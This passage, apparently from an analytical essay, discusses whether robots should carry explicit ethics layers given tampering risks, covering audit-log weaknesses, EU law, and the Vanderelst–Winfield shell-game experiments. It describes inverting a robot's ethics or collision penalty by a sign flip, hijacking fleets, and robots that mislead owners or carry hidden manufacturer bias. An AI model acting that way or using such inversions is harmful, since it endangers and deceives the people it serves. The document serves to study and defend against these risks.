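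The recorder's storage is also limited, and when it is full, it overwrites the oldest records. At one record every two seconds, the draft's suggested default for movements and short-range sensors, a robot produces 43,200 records a day, so a recorder with room for a million would fill up in about 23 days. The careful user from the earlier calculation needed about 120 encounters to suspect a robot that misled her one time in twenty. At three encounters a day, that takes 40 days, and the recorder would already have overwritten the records from the first 17.

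An intruder could also destroy evidence. The draft allows the recorder to be a program inside the robot's own controller, where someone with administrator rights could edit it. Each record has a checksum, but it is a non-cryptographic one, which is meant to catch accidental errors. Anyone who changes a record can simply calculate a new checksum. A stronger design would link the records:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

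Here $r_i$ is the latest record, $H$ is a cryptographic fingerprint function, and each fingerprint $h_i$ depends on all the records before it. If the robot regularly sent its latest fingerprint to an independent server, an intruder could not rewrite earlier records undetected. The intruder could still send false records from then on, or send so many that the recorder overwrote the real ones.

### Does anyone have to provide this protection?

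In what he calls a law, Ashby argues that customers who don't specify a secure, ethical system will get an insecure, unethical one. In his theory, a control system needs nine properties to be both effective and ethical, but it can be effective without three of them: ethics, integrity and transparency. Designers under pressure to save money will therefore leave those three out if nobody asks for them.

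"Law" is too strong a word, since some engineers build in security without being told to. Ashby also admits that he can't prove his nine properties are sufficient, and he would add a tenth if someone found a counterexample. As a prediction about companies, though, the law fits the robots with serious security flaws that researchers have found on sale. Companies are especially likely to skimp on protecting an ethics layer, because a robot with an unprotected layer looks and behaves exactly like one with a protected layer until somebody attacks it.

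The European Union has started to specify such protection. Its Machinery Regulation, which covers many robots, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements bear directly on tampering:

- Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.
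- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks call for it.
- Operators must not be able to change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazardous situation.
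- Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

The regulation also requires that losing a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A care robot that froze while lifting someone because it couldn't reach its server would probably violate this requirement. For autonomous machines, manufacturers must keep data on safety software's decisions for one year. The ethical black box would need room for almost 16 million records to store a year of data at one record every two seconds, though the law covers only safety-related decisions.

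These duties protect against hazards, which the regulation defines narrowly as potential sources of injury or damage to health. A robot that withheld insulin reminders would be hazardous, but one that made its owner lose money in a shell game would not, even if someone had completely inverted its ethics. The five-year and one-year records exist only to show authorities that a machine complies, so the regulation gives a cheated owner no right to see them. Shops can also keep selling robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before the start date.

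The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers more kinds of product and isn't limited to physical injury. It requires makers of connected products to protect programs and settings against changes that the *user* has not authorised. That would help against hackers, but not against an owner who wants a more selfish robot. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027.

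Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, including by corrupting the data or models they learn from. These duties do not apply yet, and many robots may fall outside the high-risk class when they do. A simple ethics layer may not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover programs that only execute rules written by people. The shell-game formula nearly fits that description, although the simulation that supplies its inputs makes the case less clear.

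The main robot standards add little on this point. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots but not robots in homes, has included cybersecurity since its 2025 revision, but only as far as it affects safety. BS 8611 deals with ethics, but Charisi and colleagues note that it identifies issues a designer should consider without prescribing what the ethical requirements should be.

| Change to the robot | Machinery Regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 15 |
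| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker makes a care robot dangerous | Covers it | Covers it | Covers it if the system is high-risk |
| Hacker makes a robot give bad financial advice | Outside its safety duties | Covers it | Covers it if the system is high-risk |
| Owner picks a selfish but physically safe setting | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Manufacturer adds a hidden bias towards its own products | Outside its safety duties | Not aimed at this | Not aimed at this |

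All three laws exclude machines made only for military use, so protection for Arkin's governor would depend on military policy. Cars also fall outside the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. International rules on car cybersecurity require manufacturers to manage the risk of attack but don't specify whose life a car should favour.

None of these laws requires a robot to have an ethics layer, or anyone to show that an existing layer ranks outcomes correctly. The last row of the table is the hardest case to deal with. If a manufacturer gives its own products a small bonus through an ordinary update, the signature is valid and the robot records a legitimate intervention. Somebody would first have to find the bias. Consumer law could then punish the company for misleading its customers, and the AI Act separately bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm.

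## Should robots carry explicit ethical rules at all?

The surest way to stop attackers from inverting a robot's ethics layer is to leave it out, and no law requires manufacturers to include one. By 2018 Vanderelst and Winfield leaned towards omitting it from safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, although in 2016 they had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment.

### Two conclusions from the same runs

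In the 2016 version of the shell-game paper, Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots as a pragmatic way to keep robots from harming the people in their care. They also wanted legislation against misuse, and warned that without it, ethical robots would make malpractice more likely.

The 2018 version has the same runs and three formulas. In it, Vanderelst and Winfield conceded that failing to build an ethical machine when one can might seem unethical, but said their results cast serious doubt on this. They now thought the risk of corruption too great, even with strong governance, to be comfortable with ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots. Winfield admitted the change in a 2018 article on the robotics news site Robohub, *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. Two years earlier, he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but now he was "not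 so sure".

The two versions differ mainly in the people they identify as risks. The 2016 version focuses on unscrupulous designers and manufacturers and mentions hackers once. The 2018 version adds owners and technicians, and describes hackers as the most serious risk.

This could explain the new conclusion, although Vanderelst and Winfield don't say so. A designer who wants a harmful robot can write its controller from scratch, so honest manufacturers can't stop him by leaving ethics layers out, and the law is the natural remedy. But a hacker has to work with whatever the manufacturer installed, so leaving the layer out might deprive him of something useful.

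*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators to critics of machine ethics. One of them, Winfield, describes his work as science, an attempt to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all. He says he remains sceptical about explicitly ethical machines in the real world, but he calls implicit ethical agents, which are simply designed to avoid bad outcomes, inevitable and a good thing.

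*Machine Ethics*, the introduction by Winfield, Michael and colleagues to a journal issue from the same year, sets conditions for any explicitly ethical machine that does reach the market. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society should examine its rules. The machine should log every ethical decision, and someone, perhaps the same panel, should review them all during a probationary period. After that, only accidents and near misses would need a full investigation. These checks would probably catch a badly chosen rule, but they would do less against a hacker, who could wait for the probation to end.

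Winfield's doubts have lasted. He called his 2025 account of the hole experiment *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*.

### Is an ethical robot "uniquely vulnerable"?

The 2018 conclusion depends heavily on the claim that explicit ethics makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable" to cyber attack. The claim has three premises:

1. The ethical rules take up a few lines of code, which become a single point of vulnerability.
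2. An ethical robot knows what hurts people.
3. A robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon.

The shell game supports the first premise, since changing one line was enough. But a short edit only helps an attacker who has already broken in, so his chance of success is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of then making the right change. Suppose he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in. Once in, he succeeds 90% of the time if the rules are in one line, and 30% of the time if the robot's good behaviour is spread through the whole program. The concentrated design is then three times as risky. But if better security cut the chance of a break-in to 1 in 10,000, the concentrated design would be safer than the scattered one was before. A few lines are also much easier to protect and check than a whole program.

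Concentrating the critical code in fewer lines may even help against accidents. If a random typing mistake is equally likely to land on any line of a 100,000-line program, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a single critical line. With 50 critical lines, the chance of hitting one is 50 times as high, though each hit might do less damage.

In the joint reply, Winfield gives a second reason. He says that any robot can be hacked, but that ethical ones are unusually vulnerable because compromising their rules is so dangerous. This concerns how much harm a successful attack does, and doesn't show that ethical robots are easier to attack. So the argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

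### What a robot knows without an ethics layer

Even without explicit ethical rules, a robot already has a lot of the knowledge that could be used to hurt people. A driverless car has to detect pedestrians and predict where they will walk to avoid hitting them. Route planners commonly score many possible paths and subtract points for those that come close to a person. If someone changed the sign of that penalty, the car would favor the paths closest to people, even without an ethical rule to invert. That edit is as short as the one in the shell game. The OpenAI language model and the drug-discovery software also had no ethics layer, and a changed sign was enough to make each of them produce what it was supposed to avoid.

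Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) describe an even simpler machine in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. It watches patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers them insulin when the level reaches a threshold. The estimate is difficult, but Cave and colleagues see almost no ethical reasoning in the machine, because it just applies one unambiguous rule. Yet reversing one comparison sign would make it offer insulin to patients whose blood sugar was already low, and the insulin could kill them.

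An ethics layer adds knowledge that the robot's ordinary job doesn't require. For example, a model of its owner's fears and of how much she values her independence is useful to a robot that decides when to overrule her, but not to one that only fetches things. Cave and colleagues also warn that a machine able to give convincing ethical explanations could use them to make people accept serious harm. This worry seems realistic, given that the students gave up correct answers after talking to a misleading adviser. The second premise is therefore fairly strong for care robots and advisers but weak for cars.

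The case for omitting explicit ethical rules is weakest for robots run by language models. Such a model learns from its training text what hurts people, and leaving out the robot's constitution doesn't remove that knowledge. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas anticipated this in the joint reply, arguing that a robot able to learn all kinds of facts will also learn about harm, and that it seems unwise to build one without teaching it that harm is bad.

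Some evidence suggests that explicit rules make these robots harder to invert. In Google DeepMind's test with a model whose sense of good and bad was supposedly flipped, long constitutions prevented most of the reversed answers. Cave and colleagues suggested that ethical reasoning might make machines more resilient, but warned that this reasoning might be especially easy to corrupt. The DeepMind result favours the first possibility, but only if the attacker leaves the constitution in place.

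### Ordinary machines as weapons

Vanderelst and Winfield cite no evidence for the third premise, and as a general statement it is false. People have turned many machines without any ethics layer into weapons:

- In July 2016 police in Dallas attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards a gunman who had killed five officers, and detonated it, killing him.
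- During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped small bombs from drones of a kind anyone could buy in a shop.
- In August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas while Venezuela's president was speaking.
- In the war in Ukraine, both armies have used huge numbers of cheap drones, based on models for hobby racing, as flying bombs.

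None of these attackers needed the machine to know anything about ethics. They needed it to carry explosives and go where they steered it.

But in all four cases the attackers already had possession of the machine. Vanderelst and Winfield were thinking of hackers who take over other people's machines, and far fewer cases of that are on record. The researchers who took control of the Jeep in 2015 could interfere with its brakes and steering, which would have been enough to kill the driver. In 2024 intruders took over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities, shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers and chased a dog with one of the machines. The vacuum cleaners did little physical damage because they are small and slow, and an ethics layer would not have changed that.

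The premise is more plausible for a whole fleet. A person can steer only one car at a time, so a hacker who wanted to attack with 10,000 cars would need 10,000 drivers or a program that chose the targets. An ethics layer that ranked every manoeuvre by its effect on people would provide most of that program. However, the hacker could instead reverse the collision penalty in an ordinary route planner, if he could find it, so leaving out explicit ethics doesn't protect the fleet if that penalty is just as easy to reverse.

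An attacker's gain from the ethical layer therefore depends on the machine. He gains almost nothing on a small drone, while on a car he may gain a better-organised version of what the planner already contains. A care robot's layer gives him a model of a particular person and perhaps a way to persuade her to do things, neither of which he could get by controlling the motors. The robot also goes on choosing harmful actions after he has left.

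Erica Neely, a philosopher who also contributed to the joint reply, thinks it unreasonable to demand that any machine be free from misuse. She writes that one can drop a heavy object out of a window onto someone's head, yet nobody concludes that all objects should be light. This is a good argument against banning a machine merely because misuse is possible. Vanderelst and Winfield could reply that a car's ethics layer is more like a heavy object already balanced on the windowsill, so what matters is how likely it is to fall and how useful it is there.

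### The case for machines that are merely safe

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), two philosophers of technology, argued against artificial moral agents, meaning robots that reason about morality without a person's input at the time. Their paper, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, came out in the same month as the 2018 shell-game paper, but its objections had little to do with hackers. They point out that many ordinary machines can hurt people, and that engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the machine. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. They see no reason to treat robots differently, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

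The critics also reject the idea that a moral robot could prevent its own misuse, because what counts as misuse is often unclear. In their example, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car's built-in breathalyser won't let it start. If the car could weigh up the situation and let her go, that might save her life or kill two strangers. Adam Poulsen, who led the joint reply and generally favours explicitly ethical care robots, agrees with the critics here. He would never let a breathalyser make ethical decisions, because a dilemma like this could lead it to a harmful choice.

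Safety features can be inverted too. If somebody reversed the signal from a lift's door sensor, the door would close only when a person was in the way. But the door could do no other harm, and someone would soon call an engineer. Restricting the context in which a machine operates also limits the harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers couldn't predict its moves, but it was harmless because it could only play Go, and reversing its goal would only make it lose.

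Neely doubts that restricting the context will work for general-purpose robots, which people want precisely because they can deal with many different situations. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend explicitly ethical robots on similar grounds. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but describe three kinds of situation in which a merely safe robot falls short:

- **The robot could prevent harm it didn't cause.** A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull them out either.
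- **Two people's safety conflicts.** A robot nurse with too little medicine for all its patients has to decide who gets it.
- **Safety conflicts with another value.** A robot designed only for safety might press a patient to take medicine that she has decided to refuse.

The first of these is the least convincing, because designers could give a lifeguard robot a fixed rule to pull out anyone who is drowning. The second and third are harder to cover with fixed rules. Cave and colleagues offer a useful test for when such rules are enough. In an automated factory where the only moral concern is that machines stop when a person walks in, designers can write the complete rule in advance, even if detecting the person is difficult. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when experts cannot state a complete rule and the possible situations are too varied to list. A patient's right to refuse treatment often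 creates such cases.

Keith Miller and colleagues criticized the hole experiment, arguing that a more *capable* robot would have saved more of the proxy humans and that a more ethical one would not. They are right about the dithering robot. But as Formosa and Ryan reply, even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone, and then it needs some basis for choosing.

Formosa and Ryan recommend explicit ethics only where leaving the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. They include driverless cars, because a car about to crash has no time to consult a person. Winfield uses the same example to show where explicit ethics would be unwise. The nine objections to moral machines that Formosa and Ryan set out to answer don't include the possibility that someone could corrupt the machine. Their three situations show that an intact ethical layer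 can do good that a safe design can't, but a manufacturer also needs to know the risk of someone corrupting that layer.

### Letting safety overrule ethics

As a compromise, Poulsen proposes in the joint reply that safety features should always take priority over ethical decisions. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something close ahead. An ethical component can let an impatient user take over the steering because she values her independence. If she is about to hit somebody, the safety system locks her out of the steering and the wheelchair drives itself again.

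This design limits the harm that inversion can do. If someone reversed the ethical component, it might refuse her the controls whenever she wanted them. That would be cruel, but it wouldn't make the wheelchair run anyone over. To make it run someone over, the attacker would also have to disable the safety stop, which could be a simple circuit on separate hardware.

A safety system that always prevented contact would stop a robot from doing some of the good that explicit ethics was supposed to make possible. It would have blocked Winfield's robot, which saved the person from the hole by deliberately risking a low-speed collision with her. It would also block the childcare robot that Susan and Michael Anderson describe in the same reply, which rightly pushes a child over to keep him from running in front of a car. Designers could let the ethics layer override the safety stop in emergencies,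 but an inverted layer could then use the same override to hurt people.

The compromise still seems worthwhile for most care robots, because they often decide whether to remind someone, wait or call for help, and none of these actions requires physical force.

### Comparing the harms

Whether a robot should have an ethics layer depends on whether the layer prevents more harm while intact than it adds when someone corrupts it. The comparison has to allow for the fact that attackers can also take over robots without a layer. Counting harm per robot per year, the layer is worthwhile if

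$$(1-p_1)\,B > p_1 H_1 - p_0 H_0$$

Here $B$ is the harm that an intact layer prevents, minus any harm its mistakes cause. The chance that someone corrupts the robot in a given year is $p_1$ with the layer and $p_0$ without it. $H_1$ and $H_0$ are the corresponding amounts of extra harm the corrupted robot does before somebody stops it. The claim that ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable means that $p_1$ is much larger than $p_0$, $H_1$ is much larger than $H_0$, or both.

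Nobody has measured any of these quantities. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of no explicitly ethical machine in real-world use, only a handful of laboratory prototypes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the comparison. Harm means serious injuries or deaths. In the first two rows, the layer doubles the chance of a successful attack because it makes the robot a more attractive target.

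| Robot | $B$ | $p_0$ and $p_1$ | $H_0$ and $H_1$ | Harm prevented per million robot-years | Harm added per million robot-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care robot | 0.01 | 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 and 3 | about 10,000 | 550 |
| Car whose layer can impose any manoeuvre | 1 in 10 million | 1 and 2 in 100,000 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Car whose layer acts only if a crash is unavoidable | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 for both | 0.1 for both | 0.1 | 0 |

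The care robot's layer prevents about 18 times as much harm as it adds, even though a corrupted robot with the layer is six times as harmful as one without. With the other numbers unchanged, the layer remains worthwhile until attackers corrupt about one robot in 300 a year. If the layer prevented only a tenth as much harm, that threshold would be about one in 2,900.

The first car shows why Winfield singled out driverless cars. Ordinary collision avoidance already prevents most of the crashes that a car can prevent, so a layer for moral dilemmas prevents little additional harm. If that layer can also steer the car at any time, it adds 90 times as much harm as it prevents. The second car has the same small benefit without the added risk, because its layer is inactive on almost every journey and is therefore useless to an attacker who wants to hurt people. The benefit is so small, though, that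 the manufacturer could probably save more lives by spending the money on better brakes.

If explicit rules make a robot harder to corrupt, as the constitutions did in the DeepMind test, $p_1$ can be smaller than $p_0$. The right-hand side may then be negative, in which case the layer would be worthwhile even if it prevented no other harm.

Expected harm leaves out how many cars are attacked at once, which matters a great deal for fleets. Suppose a million cars have the layer that can impose any manoeuvre, and each has a 2 in 100,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year. That could mean that attackers take over 20 separate cars each year and cause about 10 serious injuries or deaths. It could also mean that once in 50,000 years, on average, somebody takes over all million cars at once and causes about 500,000 serious injuries or deaths. The yearly average is the same, but a government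 could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second. Vanderelst and Winfield raised the second risk when they imagined hackers changing the ethics settings of an entire fleet. Manufacturers could make such an attack less likely by sending each software update to a small part of the fleet first, whether or not the cars have an ethics layer.
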